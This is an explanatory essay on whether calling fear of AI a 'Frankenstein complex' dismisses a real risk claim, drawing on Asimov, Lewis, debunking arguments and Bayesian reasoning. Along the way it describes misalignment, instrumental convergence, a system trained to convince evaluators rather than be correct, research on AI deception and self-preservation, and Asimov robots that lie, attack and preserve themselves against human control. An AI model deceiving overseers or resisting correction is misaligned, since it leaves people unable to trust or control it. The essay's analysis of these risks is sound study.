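# Does calling fear of AI a "Frankenstein complex" treat a risk claim as a psychological defect?

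## What the label says and what the dispute is about

The Frankenstein complex is the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov coined the phrase in the 1940s for a fear of robots that he thought largely unreasoned. Commentators now apply it, along with the newer terms "technophobia" and "technopanic", to people who worry about artificial intelligence, and so explain the worry by the person's state of mind. Critics object that a worry about AI usually contains a claim about the world, which may be true or false, and that diagnosing the person doesn't answer the claim. Defenders reply that much public fear does come from novels and films, and that people should be able to say so.

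### Asimov's phrase

The SF Encyclopedia's *Frankenstein Monster* entry traces the phrase "Frankenstein complex" to "Little Lost Robot", a story Asimov published in the magazine *Astounding* in March 1947. In the version printed in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), a mathematician applies it to a colleague who has just warned him about robots with a weakened safety rule, but he immediately grants that her complex has some justification. Asimov later defined it without that concession, as "the unreasoning human fear of robots", in a 1985 book quoted on a page from Aberystwyth University.

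The plot he was objecting to is easy to state: an inventor builds a robot and the robot destroys him. Asimov (1964), in *The Rest of the Robots*, recalled reading it over and over in the science-fiction magazines of his youth. He traced it to Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), and behind both to Faust, who suffers for seeking forbidden knowledge. Asimov found the story dull and resented its moral. A robot, he argued, is an artifact like a knife or a pressure cooker. Engineers give knives hilts and cookers safety valves, and they would build safeguards into robots too. (He somewhat overstated his own originality. As the SF Encyclopedia points out, Eando Binder and others had already published stories about friendly robots.)

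Asimov accepted in this argument that robots can be dangerous. A pressure cooker has a valve because it can explode, and he admitted that a robot's safeguards might be imperfect. He objected to people who treated the danger as a punishment for blasphemy rather than an engineering problem. Someone who asks whether the safeguards work does not obviously have a psychological defect.

### What "complex" adds

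The word "complex" came from psychoanalysis. The Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung gave his subjects a hundred words, one at a time, and noted which drew slow, emotional or peculiar responses. In *The Complex*, the Jungian analyst Marcus West recounts that Jung took these responses as signs of a "feeling-toned complex": a cluster of emotionally charged material that clashes with the person's conscious attitude and that the person only partly controls. Jung wrote that a complex can possess a person, and he compared someone in that state to a defendant with diminished responsibility.

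The word "complex" soon took on a looser meaning. The British physician W. H. R. Rivers (1920) complained that during the First World War people had begun to use it for fully conscious worries about recent events. Rivers wanted to keep the term for the products of suppressed experience, and wrote that in this narrower sense it has "essentially a pathological implication". Asimov, writing for a popular magazine, probably meant something nearer to the loose sense, but the word still carried its medical connotation.

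Unlike "complex," the word "worry" can be followed by a claim. If a tenant worries that the boiler leaks gas, someone can check, and the tenant may turn out to be right. Nobody can be right by having a complex. Calling alarm a complex places its cause inside the person and suggests that the person is badly placed to judge the matter. People who use the word as a put-down leave out Jung's view that everybody has complexes, a fact he considered banal. In his usage, people who feel no concern about AI would have them too.

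### Technophobia and technopanic

Technophobia is the fear or avoidance of technology, and the word implies that the fear exceeds the danger. Cleveland Clinic's *Technophobia*, a patient-information page, lists artificial intelligence among the things that people with technophobia may fear, and names media portrayals of "technology gone wrong" as a possible contributor. Technophobia is not a diagnosis in the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, though some clinicians treat it like a specific phobia. Khasawneh (2018), in *Technophobia*, found that researchers used the word interchangeably with "computer anxiety" and "computer phobia", and his own data analysis divided technophobia into five sub-dimensions.

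"Technopanic" describes the reaction of a society rather than of one person, as "technophobia" does. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), the policy analyst Adam Thierer defined technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology. He adapted the idea from "moral panic", the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for an episode in which the press, politicians and accredited experts cast some group or condition as a threat to society's values. Taken literally, Thierer's definition would also fit an intense response to a real danger. He implies that the response is mistaken through a second idea, threat inflation, which he borrowed from foreign policy scholars. It means that elites stir up more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify".

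So nobody can correctly call a fear a "phobia" or a "panic" without first estimating the danger. That estimate is easy for a fear of cash machines, which Cleveland Clinic mentions. But people disagree about how dangerous AI is, and anyone who uses either word for fear of it has already assumed an answer.

### A frightened passenger and a cracked wing

Suppose a woman who has always been afraid of flying sees a real crack in the wing before take-off and tells the crew.

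Suppose a passenger says that the wing of her plane is cracked and could fail. Her statement is a risk claim: it assigns some probability to some harm, and its truth doesn't depend on who makes it or why. Her judgement that the flight is dangerous is a threat perception. The fear that makes her heart pound is an emotion. If dread has also kept her from flying for years and seriously harmed her life, she may have a disorder as well.

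Any of these can occur without the rest. The mechanic who inspects the wing may agree with her and feel calm. A man three rows back may grip his armrests through a flight he knows is safe. Therapy might cure the woman's phobia without mending the wing. The captain may be right that she is always like this, but he has still learned nothing about the wing. A long record of false reports would give him some reason to expect no crack, but it would be a poor substitute for looking.

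The phrase "Frankenstein complex" can conflate several different accusations. Someone who uses it to answer the claim that advanced AI could escape human control may mean that the claim is false, or that the person making it has misjudged the danger, is frightened, or is in some way unwell. Each accusation needs its own evidence.

### The risk claim about AI

Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a trained system will do. A system may therefore come to pursue goals that differ from those its developers or users intended, which researchers call misalignment. If the system is capable enough, and people have given it enough access to computers, money or infrastructure, it could cause severe harm in pursuit of those goals and obstruct attempts to correct it. It would not need to be conscious or hate anyone to do this.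 In the worst case, people could no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out much the same conditions: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. It defines the capabilities purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and makes no assumption about subjective experience. One experiment it describes shows how a goal can go wrong without ill will. Human evaluators wanted correct answers, but training on their feedback rewarded answers they approved of, and the system became better at convincing them it was correct without becoming correct more often.

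The usual argument that such a system would resist correction is known as instrumental convergence. As Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, acquiring resources, staying in operation and avoiding interference are useful for almost any objective, so a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to do these things whatever its objective is.

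Frankenstein's creature kills because his maker abandoned him and other people recoiled from him. He knows whom he is hurting, and the plot depends on his grievance. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute (2017), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says the real risk from AI "isn't malice but competence", much as a good chess program beats its opponent without disliking them.

Proof that machines have no feelings would rebut the revenge plot but not the misalignment claim. To rebut that claim, a sceptic has to argue that AI systems will never gain the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts make these arguments, while others find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible.

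In both stories a maker still loses control of the thing made, which is presumably why the label comes to mind. But some worries about AI do not share even that much with Shelley's plot. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is the raw power it would confer and the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. Diagnosing people with a fear of their own creation does not address this argument. Nielsen also writes that many people find a rogue machine implausible and have mistakenly dismissed the whole risk for that reason.

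### The critics' thesis and the defenders' thesis

Critics say that calling the worry a Frankenstein complex is psychologizing, because it explains why someone holds a view instead of assessing whether the view is true. They also call it pathologizing, because it explains the view as the result of a defect. The most careful version of this criticism does not depend on the explanation being wrong. Even if every worried person got the idea from *The Terminator*, the goals of the AI systems now in training would be the same. The diagnosis is also hard to rebut, because a person who responds with more arguments can look more obsessed.

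The online catalogue *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* mixes psychological replies with other kinds. Some entries suggest that people invent AI doom because they need a deity or an end of the world, or that the idea sounds too much like fiction. Another argues that financial markets show no sign that investors expect superintelligence soon. The market argument is at least about AI, though mainly about timing, while the suggestion about deities is about the people who worry.

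The defenders' best case is about the public's fear of AI and doesn't dispute the engineers' arguments. *Frankenstein* (1818) and *R.U.R.* (1921) told the story of artificial beings turning on their makers before anyone had built an electronic computer, so the story cannot have started as a response to evidence about computers. Most people have never read a technical paper on misalignment, but a great many have seen films that tell this story. If their alarm comes from the films, its strength is very weak evidence of how large the danger is, and rules that a government writes to calm it may be bad rules.

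In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) treat repeated allusions to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror* as one sign of a technopanic. They fear that extreme rhetoric crowds out reasoned debate and leads to rules that block useful innovation. They also concede that calling something a technopanic does not make the technology harmless, and that many critics of AI argue soberly. Yet their examples of extreme rhetoric include a statement by the physicist Max Tegmark that if a superintelligence destroyed humanity, it would probably do so because it was competent and had misaligned goals, not because it had turned evil or become conscious. His statement may be alarming, but it describes a different danger from the one in *Frankenstein*.

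In these forms, the theses conflict less than the tone of the dispute suggests. Critics and defenders of the label can agree that films frighten people and that films don't show what AI will do. The theses conflict when someone concludes that the danger is small because the fear comes from fiction.

### Three questions, and what could answer them

That sentence about fiction and danger raises three separate questions: whether the danger is real, whether public fear follows fiction, and whether the inference from one claim to the other is valid. Evidence about one question can be useless for the others.

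Whether the danger is real depends on how AI systems behave in tests and in use, how training shapes their goals, and how well safeguards hold. The review by Uuk and colleagues provides this kind of evidence. They rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. The ratings covered whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it addressed the full scope of the property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. The verdict is provisional because no study scored high on carrying over to real use and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. Readers who suspect bias because the lead author works at the Future of Life Institute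 can check the ratings, which do not depend on how anyone feels about AI.

Surveys and experiments can test whether public fear of AI comes from fiction. Researchers can ask people where their ideas about AI came from, show a robot film to one group and not to another, or compare people who know the arguments for AI risk with people who do not. Psychological scales can help to separate dread from a considered judgement of danger. All of these studies measure people's beliefs and feelings about AI, so they cannot establish whether AI is dangerous.

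Whether a belief's origin counts against its truth is mainly a question of logic, which no poll or laboratory test can settle by itself. Earlier fears that attracted similar names offer a partial check, since they show how often the feared technology turned out to be harmless and how often harmful. But the logical question comes first, because if a belief's origin has no bearing on its truth, even conclusive proof that films cause all public fear of AI would not change the probability of harm.

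## Whether explaining a fear can show that it is mistaken

People who answer a warning about AI with the words "Frankenstein complex" usually leave their argument unstated. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Many people fear that AI systems will turn on their makers.
2. They fear it because novels and films have told them that story for two centuries.
3. Novels and films are not evidence about AI systems.
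4. So there is nothing to fear.

The first three statements may all be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. (Researchers have studied whether fiction causes the fear, but we can assume for the sake of argument that it does.) If people got their fear from stories, then their fear is no evidence that AI is dangerous, but the absence of that one kind of evidence is not evidence that AI is safe.

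Tracing a fear to stories doesn't show that it is mistaken without a further premise, such as that whatever people learn to fear from stories is harmless. That premise is false, since children learn from fairy tales to fear wolves and poison, and both can kill them.

### Bulverism

In a 1941 essay, the literary scholar and novelist C. S. Lewis described the mistake of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be wrong. Lewis named it after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. As a small boy, Bulver heard his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and heard his mother reply that he only said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anybody. According to the John Locke Foundation's *That's Not an Argument* (2019), Lewis was aiming at the Freudians and Marxists of his day. Later that decade,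 Asimov took the word "complex" in "Frankenstein complex" from psychoanalysis.

Lewis objected to explaining a belief psychologically before checking whether it is true. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, he compares checking a belief to checking a sum: the only way to find out whether the answer is right is to work through it yourself. If the answer is wrong, you can then reasonably ask whether wishful thinking caused the mistake, but if it is right, the person's wishes are irrelevant.

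Lewis also saw that this method can be used against anyone. All beliefs have causes, he wrote in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), but some causes are also reasons. Seeing smoke causes a person to believe that there is a fire, and it is also a good reason to believe it. The Bulverist assumes that he has reasons for his beliefs while his opponent's beliefs merely have causes. But people who are relaxed about AI have causes for their beliefs too. They may own shares in an AI company, or have seen so many bad robot films that the subject seems childish to them. If having a cause refuted a belief, it would refute both the belief that AI is seriously dangerous and the belief that it isn't, but one of them must be true.

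### Where a belief's origin does matter

Philosophers call this kind of inference, in which someone concludes that a belief is false because of where it came from, the genetic fallacy. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example that involves a true risk claim. German scientists working under the Nazis were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer. Hitler hated smoking and gave his own money to an institute that studied its dangers. When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry pointed out where the idea had come from. The industry was right about the history, but that history was not evidence that smoking was safe.

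Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonizing skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Kahane replies that even if this is correct, anyone who wants to reject those views has to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave. The same would be true if the cause had been ambition or "an unresolved Oedipus complex".

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, uses ordinary cases to show that a belief's origin can be relevant to whether it is true, although logic textbooks sometimes teach that origins are always irrelevant. If a man with good eyesight believes that the cat is on the mat because he saw it there in daylight from a few feet away, the origin of his belief is an excellent reason to accept it. Bad origins are usually weaker evidence. Consulting a Magic 8-Ball (a toy that gives random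 answers to yes-or-no questions) is a hopeless method, but the toy is right about half the time, so tracing a belief to it doesn't show that the belief is false. A belief's origin would show that only if the source were "anti-reliable", Klement's term for a source that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones.

Science fiction is almost certainly anti-reliable about the details of its plots. One of Klement's possible examples is an astrologer who makes a very detailed prediction about someone's life, and a film in which a defence computer starts a nuclear war on a particular date is much the same kind of prediction. But the claim that people could lose control of very capable AI systems is broad, and adding improbable details to it in a film doesn't make it improbable. To argue from "it comes from films" to "it is false", a defender of the label would need to show that broad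 warnings of this sort have a very bad track record.

### The debunking argument

Defenders can do better if they stop trying to prove that AI is safe. They can argue instead that the frightened person has no good reason for the belief. Kahane sets out the general form of such a debunking argument:

- *Causal premise:* a person believes something because of some process.
- *Epistemic premise:* that process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
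- *Conclusion:* the person's belief is unjustified.

His simplest example is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. A more familiar one is the doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. The same argument can be applied to a man who expects machines to turn on us because he has watched films in which they do. Studios would have made those films whether or not real machines were going to be dangerous, because films about killer robots sell tickets, so the way he formed his belief gives it no support.

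This is a good argument, and it may well be sound for a large number of people.

The causal premise is hard to establish, though, because the off-track process has to explain the belief so completely that nothing truth-tracking contributed to it. Kahane points out that if Einstein had had more musical talent, he might never have taken up physics, and nobody doubts relativity for that reason. An engineer who saw *The Terminator* at twelve, became curious about AI, and then spent twenty years studying how trained systems behave is in a similar position. The film explains why she looked into the question, but it may not have influenced what she found. Or she may have spent those years collecting arguments for a fear she had never questioned, in which case the film also shaped her reasons. An outsider can't tell which from her biography and would have to read her work.

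A successful debunking argument shows that a person is not justified in believing that AI is dangerous, but it does not show that the belief is false. Someone else may hold the same belief on good grounds. Kahane adds that both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking at once.

He also notes that debunking is strongest where people run out of reasons and rely on intuition. He is writing about ethics, but something similar happens in forecasting. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% can often give arguments for taking it seriously, but usually can't derive the 30% from them. The number partly reflects a feeling about what is plausible. If films have shaped that feeling, the debunker has a case against the number, even if the arguments about misalignment are unaffected.

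### When to worry about your own influences

Pointing out that films *might* have influenced someone does not by itself debunk their fear of AI, because almost anything might have influenced them. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when learning about such an influence should lower a person's confidence. She starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen was later disturbed to notice that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while Harvard-trained philosophers who knew the same arguments tended to reject it. Upbringing and accident shape nearly all beliefs, so few would survive if every discovery of this kind undermined one. But some discoveries should undermine a belief, such as learning that you were hypnotised into it.

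Vavova's answer depends on the difference between possible and probable error. She imagines an experiment in which you watch a video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that primed them to read the data that way, but won't say which half you were in. You now have about a 50% chance of having misread the data, so you ought to be less confident. You can't argue that you must have been in the unprimed half because pet therapy works, since that assumes the belief in question is true. The experimenters might conceivably have been primed too, but they have no particular reason to think so and needn't worry.

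Vavova concludes that you should revise your confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good reason, independent of the belief and of the arguments for it, to think you are mistaken. She rejects the stricter demand that people first establish their own reliability, because nobody could meet it without assuming something.

A man who has read nothing about misalignment, and who learns that robot films push viewers' estimates of danger upwards, is in roughly the position of the participant who gets the letter, and should adjust his estimate. A woman who has worked through the technical arguments has much less to correct, unless she has reason to think the films also distorted her reading of them. Vavova is careful not to say which way the adjustment should go, since that depends on how the influence worked. Films may have lowered some people's estimates by making the subject look ridiculous.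 A sceptic who doubts the danger mainly because it "sounds like a movie" has the same reason to check for the films' influence as the man who is afraid.

### What happens to the probability

Some arithmetic makes the difference between "unsupported" and "false" easier to see. Take someone who, before hearing what anybody else thinks, gives a 10% probability to the claim that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. (The number is invented, as are the others in this example.) A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule says how to update the odds on new evidence:

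*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)*

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose that fiction makes the public afraid of AI, and that there was an 80% chance of widespread fear whether or not the danger is real. The likelihood ratio is then 80 ÷ 80, or 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change them, so the figure stays at 10% after we take public fear into account.

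Next she hears warnings from people who appear to have studied the matter. She thinks there was a 50% chance of such warnings if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't, since experts sometimes raise false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, so the odds become 2.5 to 9 and the probability rises to 2.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 22%.

Then she discovers that these people had studied nothing and were repeating film plots. They would have given the same warnings even if AI were safe, so the likelihood ratio was 1. She should go back to 10% but no lower, because the discovery gives her no evidence that AI is safe.

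Lowering her estimate below 10% would take evidence that is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one. Someone who wanted to lower it to 1% by citing public fear alone would have to show that the public is eleven times as likely to fear AI if AI is harmless as if it is dangerous. Public fear would have to be anti-reliable to that degree, and it is hard to see why anyone would believe it is.

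Debunking is useful when it shows that warnings are not independent. By the same arithmetic, two independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, would take her from 10% to about 41%. If the second person merely copied the first, she should stay at 22%. So a critic who shows that a hundred worried experts all rely on a single paper has given a good reason not to count them as a hundred independent warnings, even if the paper is correct. Klement defends a related reply to people who argue that fear of AI must have some basis because so many share it. They are treating the danger as the best explanation of the fear, so offering films as a better explanation answers their argument directly. Even the phrase "Frankenstein complex" would be appropriate in that reply.

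But if her 10% also came from films, going back to it doesn't undo their influence. She would need a starting figure from a different source, perhaps the record of disasters from earlier technologies, and that figure could be higher or lower than 10%.

### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

People who think AI is dangerous don't have to defend the films, and one of the best known of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has attacked their use as evidence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that now works on AI risk. He coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. In the essay that followed, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he complains that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, the first reply mentions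 *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

Yudkowsky objects that telling a story is different from making a forecast. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that films don't show humankind suddenly going extinct without warning. That may be more likely than a heroic victory over robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. A novelist also can't divide probability among several outcomes. Yudkowsky parodies the attempt with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A writer has to choose one outcome and fill it with detail, and every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. So a discussion that starts with whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, starts from an extremely specific claim that nobody had any reason to single out.

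Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat the films as precedent rather than prophecy, as if the nuclear war in *The Terminator* had happened on another planet. He bases this on his own conversations and offers no measurements. His main point, which doesn't depend on this claim, is that *The Matrix* is not an example of anything because none of it happened, and that the question of what AI will do has to be argued in its own right.

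Yudkowsky accepts every step of the dismissive argument except its conclusion, so telling him that films are not evidence gives him no reason to change his mind. He thinks the films hurt his case, because they make people picture armies of robots and ask who would win, when he wants them to ask how the outcome depends on the way the first systems are built. His arguments may still be bad, but a critic has to show what is wrong with them. Rejecting them because they resemble a film also lets fiction decide a factual question.

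### Cegłowski's outside argument

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb in October 2016 and published the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He disputed Bostrom's argument that a machine able to improve itself could rapidly outstrip human beings and destroy them. He also asked what sort of people believe in the danger, but he followed Lewis's order and addressed the argument first. He makes eleven objections to it. One is that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to say that it can be maximised. Another is that intelligence doesn't always help, since Stephen Hawking's brilliance would not have let him talk a cat into a carrier. A third is that a brilliant machine might lack ambition, like the smartest person Cegłowski ever met, a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*.

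Cegłowski then makes what he calls the outside argument. Suppose people in funny robes come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. You talk for an hour and can't fault anything they say, but you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He thinks you should trust what you noticed about them over their arguments and decline to join. He sees similar warning signs around AI risk: grandiose numbers, a godlike being, several routes to immortality, an urgent deadline and a request for money. He calls it a religion and says he wants to "vaccinate" his audience against it. A synopsis of the talk, quoted by Boucher, calls these ideas "a cognitive hazard that preferentially infects smart people". The talk resurfaced in Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

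The language of infection is pathologizing, but Cegłowski also makes a serious point about how easily he is persuaded. He used to drive home through Vermont at night listening to conspiracy theorists on the radio, and sometimes pulled over, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He cites the writer Scott Alexander, who found as a young man that both crackpot histories and their rebuttals convinced him, so he couldn't put much weight on being convinced. In the arithmetic above, if false arguments persuade you as often as true ones, your being persuaded has a likelihood ratio of 1. This is a good debunking argument that people can apply to themselves, but it only returns them to their original estimate and gives them no reason to go below it. It also applies to anyone persuaded by the story about Hawking's cat.

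Matthew Gray (2017), in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, replied point by point on behalf of MIRI, which had an obvious stake in the matter. He wrote that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost their money. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and you have to look at the arguments and the results to tell them apart. Gray also proposed judging an argument by whether it works better against false claims than against true ones. Showing that a claim implies 0 = 1 works against a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 5 but not against one who says that 2 + 2 = 4, while pointing out that the speaker is a clown works equally well against both.

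Gray conceded that an idea's crankish appearance is some evidence against it, but argued that this evidence loses most of its weight once you have heard the arguments and can judge them directly. His main difference with Cegłowski is that he assumes listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones, while Cegłowski is addressing people who have reason to doubt that they can. Gray doesn't fully answer that worry. He says himself that risks to human existence leave little room for experiment, so people have to rely heavily on abstract argument. Persuadable listeners should be especially wary of long arguments of that kind.

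Cegłowski similarly complained that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". That part of his case is weaker now, because the studies of deception and self-preservation that Uuk and colleagues reviewed are experiments on real systems. Outsiders can use them to check some of the claims without trusting anyone's chain of reasoning.

### When it is reasonable to judge the people

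Cegłowski's talk opens with the physicists who built the first atomic bomb, who had to ask whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. A visitor to Los Alamos who applied the outside view would have found brilliant, isolated men in the desert discussing the end of the world. Cegłowski calls their concern legitimate. The physicists worked out the answer and correctly decided that the margin of safety was satisfactory. He says they could trust the result because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well.

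A calculation like that would mean the character of the worriers hardly matters, but nobody has one for advanced AI. A member of parliament with a single afternoon for the subject can't assess the technical arguments, so she has to judge partly by the people who make them. That is reasonable if she considers things that correlate with being right or wrong, such as how their earlier forecasts turned out, what they stand to gain, and whether they reached their views separately. Robes and grand language are weaker signs. She should ask the same questions about the people who tell her not to worry. Gray thought that appearances in 2017 favoured taking the risk seriously, and listed established researchers such as Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton in support.

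If the worriers do badly on these tests, the member of parliament can discount their testimony and return to the estimate she would have made without them. How much this reassures her depends on that estimate. The householder who turns away the people in robes has little reason to worry, because a UFO was never likely to come. But if the member of parliament started with a 10% chance of serious harm, she still has to deal with that risk.

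## What Asimov's and Shelley's texts say about the fear

Asimov's robot stories are good evidence of what he meant by "Frankenstein complex", though they are no better than *The Terminator* as evidence about real AI systems. People who answer a warning with the phrase usually imply that the danger is imaginary. Asimov's essays and stories show whether he used it that way.

### Why Asimov thought the fear unreasonable

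Asimov accepted that the danger was real, as his comparison with pressure cookers shows, but he disagreed with fearful people about the remedy. In *The Rest of the Robots* he asked whether people should retreat from dangerous knowledge or use that knowledge to guard against the danger. He thought retreating would mean going back to being apes.

He also gave a history of the fear that makes it seem more reasonable than the word "complex" suggests. During the nineteenth century, he wrote, the story of Faust gave way to a belief in progress. The First World War then brought poison gas, new explosives, and aircraft to carry them behind the lines. The evil or foolish scientist became a stock character, and *R.U.R.* appeared soon after. On this account, people became afraid of science partly because they had seen it used to kill on an enormous scale. They may have been wrong to extend the lesson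 from gas to robots, but the process that produced their fear was not wholly "off track" in Kahane's sense. Asimov wrote in a 1981 book that a machine becomes frightening "in exact proportion" as human control over it decreases, and a fear that varies in this way is a response to something real.

What made the fear unreasonable, for Asimov, was a safeguard. Engineers build three laws into every robot's brain:

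1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

Giant Freakin Robot's *Isaac Asimov’s Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary* quotes Asimov as saying he had convinced himself that his laws of robotics were "both necessary and sufficient for human safety in regard to robots". He expected that people might know about the laws and still feel "an ineradicable fear and distrust", and he called this remaining fear the Frankenstein complex.

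So the accusation fits only the fear of a machine known to be safe. In "Robbie", the first story in *I, Robot*, Grace Weston worries that some part will come loose in her daughter's robot nursemaid and that it will go berserk. Her husband answers that the First Law makes this mathematically impossible, and that an engineer overhauls the robot twice a year. If he is right about the mathematics, her fear is unreasonable. But nobody can give the same assurance about present AI systems, because developers train them to avoid causing harm and cannot prove that they always will. Anyone who tells a worried person today that she has a Frankenstein complex is using Asimov's diagnosis without the proof of safety it assumes.

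Asimov's own example of the complex is less reassuring than he suggests, because the people who flee the robot are wrong about its intentions but right to keep their distance. In "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray", a robot built to work on the moon gets lost on Earth. People run from it, and one man shoots at it, though it only wants to find its equipment and start work. A mathematician at the company is frightened too, for a better reason. The robot's brain is adapted to lunar conditions, and he says no one can tell how it will react to anything else. AL-76 then builds a disintegrator out of household junk and demolishes part of a mountainside.

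### Susan Calvin's complex

"Little Lost Robot", the story in which the phrase first appears, takes place at a military research base in the asteroids. Robots there kept dragging people out of radiation that was harmless to humans in short doses, and sometimes destroyed their own brains in the attempt. At the government's insistence, the manufacturer secretly built a few robots without the clause about inaction. These robots cannot injure a person, but they can stand by while one comes to harm. When an exasperated physicist tells one of them to go and lose itself, it hides among sixty-two robots that look just like it.

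The manufacturer sends Susan Calvin, its robopsychologist, and Peter Bogert, its mathematician. Calvin wants to destroy all sixty-three robots. Bogert tells her she is exhibiting a Frankenstein complex, though he concedes that such fears are the reason for the First Law.

People who work on AI risk may recognise the pattern of their argument. Calvin wants to destroy robots worth about two million dollars, and Bogert demands one example of how a modified robot could hurt anybody. She answers that a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Bogert calls this "an awful stretch of imagination". He tells the general in charge that she is "an extreme neurotic" with paranoid tendencies, and advises him not to take her too seriously. Meanwhile he has finished a calculation showing that the modified robots are less stable than normal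 ones, with a very small chance of breaking down. He refuses to show it to her because she would use it to support her case.

The missing robot lies about its identity. It defeats one of Calvin's tests by giving the other robots an argument for staying in their seats. When she finally exposes it, it attacks her, and the physicist has to destroy it with gamma rays. (She thinks that what was left of the First Law had been holding it back.)

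In the scene that introduced the phrase, a man whose employer has money at stake uses a diagnosis to avoid addressing a claim about risk, and the claim turns out to be correct. Since Asimov chose that outcome, he can hardly have meant the scene as a model of how to answer warnings.

Calvin's reasoning differs somewhat from modern arguments about misalignment. She believes that robots unconsciously resent taking orders from inferior beings, and she attributes the lost robot's behaviour largely to wounded pride, which is close to the old revenge plot. Bogert thinks the robot hid because someone with authority urgently ordered it to get lost, and mixing with identical robots was a clever way to obey. He finds this explanation reassuring, but it is closer to what researchers worry about now, since the robot deceives people to carry out an instruction that nobody meant literally.

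### Machines that nobody can overrule

*I, Robot* ends with "The Evitable Conflict", in which four Machines plan the world's economy. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, has noticed small errors, including too much steel and a canal in Mexico that is two months late. He suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike the Machines, and plans to outlaw the Society.

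Calvin works out that the Machines have made no errors. They apply the First Law to humanity as a whole and have concluded that losing the Machines would do humanity the most economic harm. "Their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us," she explains. They are gently removing members of the Society from positions of influence. Disobeying them doesn't help, because they predict it and adjust their instructions to allow for it.

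In Asimov's 1950 story, the Machines' only goal is to look after people, and self-preservation follows from it. This is very close to instrumental convergence. Whether the story also describes a loss of control depends on whether the Machines judge human interests correctly, and the characters have no way to find out. When Byerley's staff ask a Machine about the steel, it replies that the matter "admits of no explanation". Byerley says that mankind has lost its say in its own future, and Calvin answers that it never had any. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful.

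In a later story, "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), the manufacturer wants to sell robots on Earth, where the public still fears them, and needs robots that can decide which human beings deserve obedience. It asks two robots, George Nine and George Ten, to think about the problem. They decide that mental qualities are what matter, and that by this standard they are human beings themselves, and better ones than their makers. The Three Laws remain in force, but they now protect the robots first. This happens without any malfunction or rebellion, because the laws depend on a definition of "human being" that the designers never managed to specify.

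### Do the stories cure the fear?

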